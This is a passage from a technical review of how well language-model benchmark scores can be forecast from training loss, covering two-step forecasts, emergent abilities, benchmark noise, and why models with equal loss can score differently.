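| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 10.4 | 0.9 |

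The two errors sometimes cancel and sometimes add up. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the combined forecast was more accurate than the forecast made from the actual loss, which can only be luck. On ARC-Challenge, both steps erred in the same direction.

The error in predicted accuracy also depends on how steep the sigmoid is. At its steepest, the HellaSwag curve turns a loss error of 0.01 bits per byte into an error of 2.3 points of accuracy, compared with 0.5 points for CommonsenseQA. The HellaSwag forecast was still good because its loss was very predictable. The predicted CommonsenseQA loss was 11.7% off, and the fitted formula gave an implausible irreducible loss of zero, but the flatter sigmoid kept the final error to about 3 points.

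The last column is the most relevant to a forecast from general loss. Averaged over the eight benchmarks, the C4 version missed by 2.0 points and the task-loss version by 3.8. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the averages were 3.5 and 4.2. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss as a general rule. It did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, whose large question sets make the results more trustworthy. OpenBookQA, by comparison, has only 500 questions, so chance alone can shift a measured accuracy near 50% by about 2 points. The researchers also suspect that C4 happens to contain text similar to some of the tasks.

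Developers can partly tell in advance which forecasts to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Across ten tasks (these eight and two noisier ones), this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in predicting the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from its actual loss. Using too little computation for the ladder can also make forecasts less accurate. When the ladder used 0.1% of the target's computation instead of 3.2%, the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%.

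The predicted accuracies are for a format in which each option follows the question as ordinary text, and the model's answer is the option to which it gives the lowest loss. In the more familiar format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter, and models do little better than guessing until they have several billion parameters. To predict MMLU in that format, Bhagia and colleagues needed checkpoints from up to halfway through the 7-billion-parameter model's own training. The error was only 0.3 points, but half the training run was complete by then.

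### Why a better second step can make a worse forecast

The loss on the correct answer does not measure the probability of the wrong options, although accuracy depends on that too. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability that models assign to wrong options as a main reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Bhagia and colleagues therefore tried a loss that compares the correct option with the others.

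This intermediate loss improved the second step, cutting the average error from 3.6% to 2.75% given the actual loss. But the complete forecasts got worse on several tasks, and the error on MMLU rose from 0.6 to 9.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. The values of this loss lie very close together, so a small error in predicting it can become a much larger error in accuracy. On PIQA, which has two options per question, guessing corresponds to a loss of 0.69 nats and 83% accuracy to a loss of 0.65. An error of 0.6% in the predicted loss became an error of 2.9% in the predicted accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model. A useful intermediate loss therefore has to be predictable as well as closely tied to the score.

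Bhagia and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy from parameters and tokens in a single step, but the average error exceeded 30 points. The error may be due to their particular formula, since *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that direct prediction extrapolated better than two-step prediction.

### GPT-4: a forecast that skipped the loss

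OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is often mentioned alongside these methods, but it did not convert loss into a score. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two separate forecasts. One predicted the final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data, from models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The other predicted results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, directly from computation:

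−(average of log pass rate) = α/C^k

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are fitted constants. The left side resembles a task loss because it is the average negative logarithm of a probability. But it uses the probability of writing any working program, while a task loss would use the probability of one reference solution.

OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart shows an accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

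This does not forecast the full HumanEval score. Small models almost never solve the hardest problems, so their pass rates on those problems are too low to estimate. The average logarithm of the pass rates also doesn't determine the average pass rate. Two problems with pass rates of 0.8 and 0.2 have an average pass rate of 0.5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.4. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) later adapted the formula to grade-school mathematics problems, adding a constant for the part of the failure rate that more computation would not remove.

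### How far the forecasts reached

The errors are hard to compare without knowing how far each group extrapolated. In this table, the extrapolation distance is the target model's computation divided by that of the largest model used in the fit.

| Forecast | Predictor of the score | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Loss on five kinds of general text | 5 and 10 times | Within 5% and 10% on each of six tasks |
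| Gadre and colleagues | Loss on general web text | About 24 times | 0.05% to 2.9% on an average of 17 tasks |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Loss on correct answers | About 80 and 200 times | 0.3 to 11.1 points on eight tasks |
| OpenAI | Computation alone | At least 1,000 times | Accurate for most groups of problems |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Loss on correct answers | 3,800 times, with older models added | Slightly too low on one task |

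The forecasts that extrapolated a thousandfold or more used either task loss or no loss at all. The best long-range evidence for general loss comes from the C4 version of the OLMo forecasts, which extrapolated 80-fold and 200-fold.

### From training loss to task loss

If task loss is the better predictor but training loss is what developers have, they could try to predict one from the other. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models of 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on six datasets, ranging from web pages to pure code. For each dataset they found

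task loss = K × (L − E)^κ + T

L is the training loss, and E is its irreducible part. T is the task loss that a perfect model of the training data would still have. It can be well above zero, because such a model may contain little information about the task. K and κ are fitted for each pair of dataset and task.

The exponent κ determines whether progress on the task speeds up or slows down as training loss falls. The table uses the published constants for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

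| Training loss | HellaSwag loss (κ = 1.08) | ARC-Easy loss (κ = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.08 | 4.80 |
| 2.5 | 2.59 | 3.79 |
| 2.2 | 2.31 | 2.83 |

HellaSwag loss falls at almost the same rate as training loss. ARC-Easy loss falls by about 2 nats for each nat of training loss at first and later by more than 3. Most of the multiple-choice tasks behave more like ARC-Easy, with κ below 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such questions resemble rare parts of the training text, which only larger or longer-trained models learn. For models trained on English and tested on code, κ is above 1, so each further drop in English loss lowers code loss by less.

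Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the curves on 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with 20 times as much computation as the largest model in the fit, and most of the curves extended well. If the curves fail when extended further, the researchers expect the likely cause to be errors in the irreducible losses, E and T, which are themselves extrapolations.

A similar formula connects the training losses of models trained on different datasets, which saves computation when a developer switches data. A scaling law fitted to 88 models on one dataset, then translated to a second dataset using 8 models trained on it, explained about 99% of the variation in loss on the second dataset. A law fitted to the 8 models alone explained between 45% and 97.5%.

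The benefit was smaller for task loss. Brandfonbrener and colleagues predicted the task losses of large models on new datasets from the training losses of a large model trained on FineWeb-Edu and 8 small models trained on each new dataset. The average error was 1.6% on HellaSwag and 10.2% on ARC-Easy. Extending a curve of task loss against compute gave errors of 1.7% and 14.3%.

These errors are in the loss and have not yet been converted to accuracy. On the steepest part of the OLMo curve for HellaSwag, a 1.6% error in loss would shift the predicted accuracy by almost 3 points. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried to predict the error rate directly from training loss, the fit was fairly good for an average of seven tasks but systematically wrong for some individual tasks, including HellaSwag. Their power law puts no upper limit on the error rate, although a weak model's error rate levels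 off at that of random guessing.

The error rates of models trained on the six datasets fell roughly on one curve per task when plotted against task loss, but on a separate curve for each dataset when plotted against training loss. Training data therefore seem to affect accuracy mostly through task loss, so a developer who knows the task loss needs to know little else about the data to predict accuracy.

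General loss can also give a single curve when the training data vary less. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tested models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, some trained on repeated text and others with added paraphrases. For each task, models of every size and training method fell on one curve against general validation loss. Repeating or paraphrasing text changes its content far less than replacing web pages with code, which may be why the separate curves did not appear.

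## Why can scores jump or wobble while loss falls smoothly?

As models get larger, their scores on a benchmark sometimes stay at the level of guessing for several sizes and then climb steeply. Within a single training run, the score can rise at one checkpoint and drop at the next. The loss usually falls smoothly in both cases. Some of this unevenness comes from converting probabilities into right and wrong answers, and some of it is chance. In other cases the model does seem to learn something abruptly.

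### When every token has to be right

Many benchmarks give credit only if the whole answer matches the reference. Suppose the answer is ten tokens long and a model gives each correct token probability p. If token errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p^10.

| Probability of each correct token | Task loss (nats per token) | Expected wrong tokens | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
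| 0.50 | 0.693 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 3.0 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 2.0 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 1.0 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Roughly halving the loss from 0.693 to 0.357 adds less than 3 percentage points to the score, but halving it from 0.105 to 0.051 adds 25. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly acquired a new ability.

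*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) began a dispute about such curves. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jumps come mainly from the choice of metric. They tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest sizes. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure the models improved steadily with size, much like the third column of the table.

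Small test sets can make a jump look sharper. A model that gets 0.1% of answers exactly right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so it looks unable to do the task. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, all four models scored above chance.

They also examined the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. This is some evidence that the metrics cause the jumps, but both are widely used, so they would account for many of the cases under almost any explanation.

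If the metric causes the jump, a developer can in principle forecast it by extrapolating the per-token probability and raising that to the tenth power. The extrapolation has to be precise, because a model expected to reach 0.95 that reaches only 0.93 would get 48% of answers right instead of 60%. The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors aren't, although the formula reproduced the general shape of the GPT-3 curves. A user who needs correct sums still experiences the jump, because an answer with one wrong digit is usually useless.

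### When a wrong option gains faster than the right one

Multiple-choice answers are often short, so the exact-match effect can't explain much of the irregularity in their scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Koyejo and others, 2025) traces the problem through the steps that lead from log-likelihood to accuracy. The calculation converts the log-likelihood of the correct answer into a probability, then divides it by the total probability of all the listed options. Accuracy records only whether the correct option had the highest probability.

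The researchers followed these steps for five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they computed the correlation between a model's training computation and its score. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities didn't change the correlations, because they were rank correlations and the conversion kept the models in the same order. Comparing the correct answer with the other options cut that share to about 40%, and converting the result to accuracy reduced it further.

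An invented four-option question shows how the relation between loss and score can fail. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors over the four options, so lower is better.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probability of one wrong option | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.10 | 0.10 |
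| Probability of any other text | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Loss on the right option (nats) | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| Right option's share among the four | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Brier score | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Result | Correct | Wrong |

The larger model gives the right answer more probability, so its task loss is lower. It has learned what kind of answer the question calls for and puts less probability on other text. But most of the probability this freed went to one plausible wrong answer, so the model gets the question wrong. Its Brier score also gets worse, even though that score is continuous. In the real data, replacing accuracy with the Brier score also did not restore the correlations lost when the wrong options entered the calculation.

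The probabilities of right and wrong options generally rose together as training computation increased. But at any one probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Knowing the average probability of the wrong options isn't enough to predict accuracy. Suppose that on every question the right option has 40% of the probability and three wrong ones share the other 60%. The model gets every question right if the wrong options have 20% each, but gets every question wrong if one of them always has 50%.

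These correlations are for single questions. A benchmark score averages hundreds or thousands of questions, so it can follow a fairly smooth curve even when many of the correlations are weak. Bhagia and colleagues forecast scores on some benchmarks to within about a point. Weak correlations therefore make multiple-choice scores harder to predict than loss, but not impossible to predict.

### Abilities that start at a certain loss

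Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that sudden improvements on some benchmarks remain even with a continuous metric. This suggests that the choice of metric does not cause all of them.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" tested checkpoints of models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on twelve benchmarks. The models were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. For each benchmark, scores from all three sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against pre-training loss. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam test C-Eval, and the grade-school math problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about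 2.2 nats, and then rose gradually.

This is a serious problem for forecasting. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, and all of them scored close to chance on these four benchmarks. A forecaster with only those models would have had no data for estimating where the improvement would start or how steep it would be.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that the models were still guessing. On a four-option test, a model that always chooses option A with certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% gets a better score, 0.75, but is also guessing. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model does better than guessing,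 and the models didn't score below 0.75 until the loss passed the threshold.

Du and colleagues also use this argument to question a 2023 result from Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA models on BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the published Brier scores had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks shown, which looks like emergence again. The division is a conjecture, which they inferred from how low the published scores were.

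Du and colleagues did not try continuous metrics on GSM8K, where a model must get the exact answer after several steps of reasoning, so exact-match scoring could explain the flat stretch there. Learning to answer in the multiple-choice format might explain part of the delay on MMLU, but not all of it, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think MMLU is harder because RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

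The threshold of 2.2 nats applies only to the tokenizer and text mixture used to measure it. Another developer would have to find a new value, and no one can read the threshold off the loss curve for an ability that no existing model has.

### Jumps in the probabilities themselves

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for abrupt changes in the probability of a single correct token. This measure involves no comparison with wrong options and doesn't require getting several tokens right. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that started from different random values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits.

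In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of training. It came at different times in different runs, though on average earlier in larger models, and some of the smaller models never learned the task.

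The jump coincided with a change in the models' attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens affect a prediction. Some attention heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on the token to copy. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint from before the jump, it gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that something inside the model had changed, though the models are tiny by current standards and the tasks very simple.

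Such a jump can be invisible in the average loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability of those tokens from 0.01 to 0.90. The loss on them falls by 4.5 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045 nats. If a model learns thousands of such skills at different times, the average loss can look like a smooth curve.

Chance also affects whether a model learns a skill at all. Baherwani and colleagues cite work by Rosie Zhao and others in which models of the same size either reliably solved a task or failed it, depending on their random starting values. Larger models succeeded more often. The average over many runs can then rise smoothly with size even though each run either succeeds or fails. A developer who can afford to train the largest model only once can't tell from that average whether the run will succeed.

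The order in which models learn skills may be easier to predict than the timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.86 between pairs of models in the order in which tasks reached a score of 0.5. The correlation was only 0.53 when a task instead counted as learned at half of the model's own best score.

Recent reviews take a middle position on whether the metric creates the jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that the metric explains only some of the reported cases. This seems right, because the 2023 arithmetic results are convincing for arithmetic but can't explain a sudden change in the probability of one token. When the metric creates a jump, task loss gives forecasters some warning. When task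 loss itself drops suddenly, both it and the overall loss may give no warning.

### How many tasks follow a regular curve?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common irregular curves are. They plotted score against loss for each of the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models, and only 18 (39%) followed a regular curve.

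They counted a task as regular if its score followed a nearly straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential. They gave no numerical cut-off, so another reader might sort some plots differently. The other 28 tasks fell into five groups: scores that got worse as loss fell, scores that changed direction, scores that were very noisy, scores with no visible trend, and scores with a "breakthrough", a flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

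The 39% therefore doesn't measure how many tasks can be predicted. A breakthrough task counts as irregular even though a sigmoid may fit it well, and Meta made good forecasts with sigmoids, as did Bhagia and colleagues. Lourie and colleagues correctly object that such a curve is hard to extrapolate from models on the flat part. Many of the models were also small, so some tasks may have shown no trend because they were too hard for those models.

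The same task could also look regular in one study and irregular in another. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results on ten tasks with results from DataDecide, a separate set of models. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide, where the questions had more answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a reading test, showed a trend in Gadre and colleagues' results but not in DataDecide, because DataDecide's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

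The relationship between loss and score also depended on the text used to measure the loss. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve when the loss was measured on held-out C4 text. When it was measured on code, the C4 models scored much better at the same loss.

The 2025 study used data from only two projects, and it allows that better methods may make the curves more reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments*, a 2026 follow-up by Lourie, Cho and two new co-authors, suggests that task curves have the same tuning problems as loss curves, plus more from each further stage of training and evaluation. It also argues that loss fully determines a model's abilities as long as the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against loss for their own small models, and two versions of the Transformer followed a common trend. They chose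 tasks that small models can already do, such as ARC-Easy, so this result doesn't contradict the 39%. A common trend is enough for choosing the better of two designs, even without a formula for it.

### Small test sets and neighbouring checkpoints

Some of the irregularity in scores is measurement noise. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on a random sample of n questions has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points. That is about 1.4 points for the 1,319 questions of GSM8K and 0.5 for the 10,042 of HellaSwag, so a one-point improvement could easily be luck on GSM8K but probably isn't on HellaSwag.

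Scores also change between checkpoints on the same questions, because training keeps shifting the model's probabilities slightly, which changes some answers that were nearly tied. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that ARC-Challenge scores varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 training checkpoints of models with 1 billion parameters. A developer who fits a curve to final scores is in effect using the score from a randomly chosen late checkpoint of each model.

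They then trained 20 more models of this size, changing only the random starting values or the order of the data. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between late checkpoints also varied more between these runs, so a developer can estimate a benchmark's noise from a single run.

Heineman and colleagues used Bhagia and colleagues' small models to predict the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's scores on 30 benchmarks. Prediction errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the large model's scores were noisier across its final checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.65. They suggest treating this noise as a lower limit on prediction error, so that a forecast with a smaller error is partly lucky.

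To help choose between training datasets, a benchmark needs to separate the models trained on them as well as have low noise. HellaSwag scores hardly fluctuated, but models trained on different data also scored very similarly. ARC-Challenge separated the models better but was much noisier. Heineman and colleagues therefore divided the spread of scores between models by the fluctuation between checkpoints. Across benchmarks, this signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the better of two datasets for small models was also better for a model with 1 billion parameters. The spread or the noise alone predicted this agreement poorly.

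### Averaging tasks and scoring the correct answer

The simplest way to reduce this noise is to average. If eight benchmarks each have independent noise of 2 points, their average has noise of 2/√8, or about 0.7 points. This helps explain why Gadre and colleagues could predict an average of 17 tasks far better than most single tasks. Heineman and colleagues also improved predictions by averaging the results of several late checkpoints, and by dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark, sometimes more than half of its questions.

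Another remedy is to replace accuracy with the bits per byte of the correct answer. Accuracy on a question changes only when the model's choice flips, while bits per byte changes whenever the probability of the correct answer does. Heineman and colleagues found that this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

Evidence from 2026 supports the switch, with one exception. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters on repeated text and tested them on eight common benchmarks. Accuracy varied considerably between checkpoints, while bits per byte generally gave smoother trends. Where those trends had a clear optimum, it fell at about the same batch size (the amount of text processed per training step) as the optimum for validation loss.

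The exception was a training method called DiLoCo, in which several copies of a model train separately and merge at intervals. The table compares it with ordinary training after the same number of steps.

| | Ordinary training, smaller batch | DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (nats per token) | 3.091 | 3.128 |
| HellaSwag, bits per byte | 0.898 | 0.903 |
| HellaSwag accuracy | 40.7% | 45.8% |
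| Average accuracy on eight benchmarks | 45.7% | 47.0% |

Ordinary training has slightly better validation loss and bits per byte, but DiLoCo's HellaSwag accuracy is 5 points higher. Min reports DiLoCo's best result from four configurations for each metric, which gives it a slight advantage, but a gap of 5 points on 10,042 questions is too large to be sampling noise. It may be because DiLoCo made the wrong endings less probable, which the bits per byte of the correct answer doesn't measure. Min did not test this explanation and considers DiLoCo promising but unproven.

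## Can two language models with the same loss score differently?

Two language models can have the same loss and still differ by several points on a benchmark. Large gaps appear when the models learned from different text, or when developers train them further before testing. Models that learned from the same text and had no further training usually get about the same score when their losses are equal.

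Two language models with the same loss can score differently for two reasons. The first is that loss is an average. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a validation set are about science. Model A has a loss of 4.00 nats on those tokens and 2.50 on the rest, while Model B has 3.00 and 2.51. Both average about 2.515 nats, but Model B gives the correct science tokens 2.7 times as much probability, so it will probably do better on a science test.

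Second, two models could give every text the same probability but compute it differently. Their answers would be identical until someone trained them further. Fine-tuning starts from a model's weights, so one model may adapt to a new task more easily than the other.

### What counts as the same loss

Two losses are comparable only if they come from the same text, divided into the same units. Longer tokens mean a higher loss per token, so anyone comparing models with different tokenizers has to convert to bits per byte:

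bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

Suppose one model has a loss of 2.60 nats per token and its tokens average 4.0 bytes, while another has a loss of 2.80 and its tokens average 4.5 bytes. They score 0.94 and 0.90 bits per byte, so the model with the higher loss per token is the better predictor.

The choice of validation text matters even more. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained a 417-million-parameter model on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Its loss was 3.17 nats on held-out C4 text and 4.05 nats on The Pile, a more varied collection, so changing only the text raised the loss by 0.88 nats.

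Two models must also share a training objective for their losses to be comparable. Some models learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so their loss is not comparable with that of a model that sees only the preceding text. Each comparison below therefore uses models from a single study and, where the tokenizers differ, from a single model family.

### Deep models and wide models

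A developer can arrange the same number of parameters in many narrow layers or fewer wide ones. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) found early evidence in *Scale Efficiently* that this choice affects scores more than it affects loss. They pre-trained more than 200 T5-type models, which have an encoder and a decoder and learn to fill in missing stretches of web text. They then fine-tuned the models on 17 language-understanding tasks. The layer counts in the table apply to the encoder and the decoder separately.

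| Model | Parameters | Layers | Pre-training loss | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 738 million | 24 | 1.605 | 82.87 |
| Large, deeper | 1.1 billion | 36 | 1.564 | 85.27 |
| XL | 2.9 billion | 24 | 1.487 | 84.38 |
| XL, deeper | 3.8 billion | 32 | 1.500 | 85.42 |
| XXL | 11.3 billion | 24 | 1.430 | 85.20 |

The XL model's loss is 0.077 nats lower than the deeper Large model's, but it scores 0.9 points lower. A straight line through the two standard models, Large and XL, gives a score of 83.4 at the deeper Large model's loss, 1.9 points below that model's actual score. In another pair, a 12-layer model had better perplexity than a 32-layer one but scored lower on the SuperGLUE tasks, 76.5 compared with 79.9.

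A deep encoder alone can have a similar effect. A small model with 32 encoder layers scored 0.65 points more than the standard Base model, although its loss was 0.145 nats higher. Similarly, among the translation models of Ghorbani and colleagues, those with larger encoders had higher BLEU at equal loss.

Tay and colleagues accept that loss and scores improve together over a wide range of sizes. From the standard Small model, with 61 million parameters, to XXL, loss fell by 0.59 nats and the average score rose by 11.6 points. But they argue that developers mostly choose between models of similar size, whose losses differ so little that a model's shape can affect its score more.

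Depth had a weaker effect in recent models tested without fine-tuning. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, compared two 3-billion-parameter models trained on the same 250 billion tokens. One has 512 layers, and the other has 128 layers that are twice as wide. They count the attention and feed-forward parts of a Transformer block as separate layers. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss, but it averaged 52.2 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 52.3 for the deep model.

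Despite the near-tie, the wide model did better on eight of the benchmarks, including HellaSwag and LAMBADA, which test how well a model continues a passage. The deep model did better on the other six, including MMLU and the GSM8K mathematics problems. Its lead on GSM8K was 2.8 points, only about one and a half standard errors for a test of that size, so it might be luck. The models also had different learning rates, so depth may not be the only cause.

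Both of these models use pre-layer normalisation, the usual way to keep the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. It rescales the input to each layer's computation. The original Transformer used post-layer normalisation, which rescales the sum of a layer's input and output. Chen and Wei estimate that post-layer normalisation halves the training signal every two layers as it travels back to the start of the network, so very deep networks hardly learn. Their version, Keel, gives the layer's input much more weight in the sum, which keeps the signal almost constant.

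They trained 512-layer models of both kinds. At a low learning rate, the ordinary model had a slightly lower training loss than Keel but also a lower average score (49.5 against 50.5). Keel's advantage came mostly from MMLU, two Chinese exam tests and CommonsenseQA, as did the deep model's advantage over the wide one. Du and colleagues found that scores on at least two of these tests, MMLU and C-Eval, stay at the level of guessing until loss falls far enough. If deeper or better-trained layers let scores start rising at a slightly higher loss, a small change in the model could move them by several points. That is only a guess, and a one-point average gap between single training runs is weak evidence either way.

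### The same predictions from different internals

Natural text makes it hard to test whether a model's internals matter separately from its predictions, because nobody knows the text's true probabilities. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, instead generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until their loss was close to it. Those models' predictions are all close to the true probabilities, and therefore to each other.

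Liu and colleagues took models trained to fill in masked tokens, froze them, and used a linear probe to test them on identifying features of the hidden structure behind a sentence, such as its grammatical categories. One model received ordinary training, and another had an extra objective designed to make it less useful for other tasks. The comparison also included a "lookup table", which has no learned internals and gives the probe the exact probabilities.

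| Model | Pre-training loss | Task A accuracy | Task B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models differ by only 0.002 nats in loss but by almost 7 points on each task. The lookup table has a perfect loss and the worst scores. So the probe must be using something the ordinary model picked up while learning to predict, beyond the predictions themselves.

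Developers wouldn't use the harmful objective in practice, but ordinary choices also made a difference. At nearly the same loss, larger models beat smaller ones by 6.9 points on text from a random grammar, 4.5 on text from a simpler random process, and 2.0 on text written by a language model. Accuracy also kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues explain this by flatness, or how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Training uses small random batches of text, and text is unpredictable, so each batch shifts the parameters even after the loss has reached its minimum. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, these shifts gradually move a model towards flatter minima. In one comparison, the ordinary model had a measured sharpness of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the sabotaged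 one.

The proof covers a simpler training algorithm than the one used in most of the experiments. It also assumes that the model has reached the minimum loss, which models of natural text have not. The experiments show that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal usefulness, but the size of the gaps may not carry over to real models.

### Weight decay and fine-tuning

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a similar effect on natural text. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. With a typical learning rate of 0.0004 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.004% of a parameter's value. Developers usually choose the weight decay that gives the lowest validation loss.

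Han and colleagues pre-trained models with different amounts of weight decay and fine-tuned them on six sets of worked answers, covering mathematics, medicine, reading and other subjects. The table compares the settings that gave the lowest loss with those that gave the highest average score after fine-tuning.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with lowest loss | Weight decay with best score after fine-tuning |
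|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the model with the lowest loss was not the best one to fine-tune. The exception is weaker evidence than the others because it rests on only three settings for that model.

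The last row is the closest to common practice, since developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. With weight decay of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, the losses were 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706 nats. Before fine-tuning, average accuracy on five common benchmarks fell as loss rose, from 61% to 60% to 56%. But after fine-tuning on the worked answers, both models with higher weight decay did noticeably better than the one with the lowest loss. Loss therefore predicted how well the models performed before fine-tuning, but not how well they would learn from it.

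The result does not seem to depend on one choice of fine-tuning settings. Han and colleagues fine-tuned 216 versions of the OLMo-2 models with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay, and more weight decay in pre-training still led to better results. They also found that a linear probe could read the sentiment and topic of a text more accurately from models with higher weight decay, which fits the results of Liu and colleagues. But they point out that this is a correlation, and they did not show that the clearer internal structure causes the better learning.

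Low loss is still useful for choosing a model to fine-tune. Models with lower loss tended to score better after fine-tuning, though each group had at most ten models. Han and colleagues also expect that for very large models, or those trained for much longer, a much lower loss may matter more than the ability to adapt.

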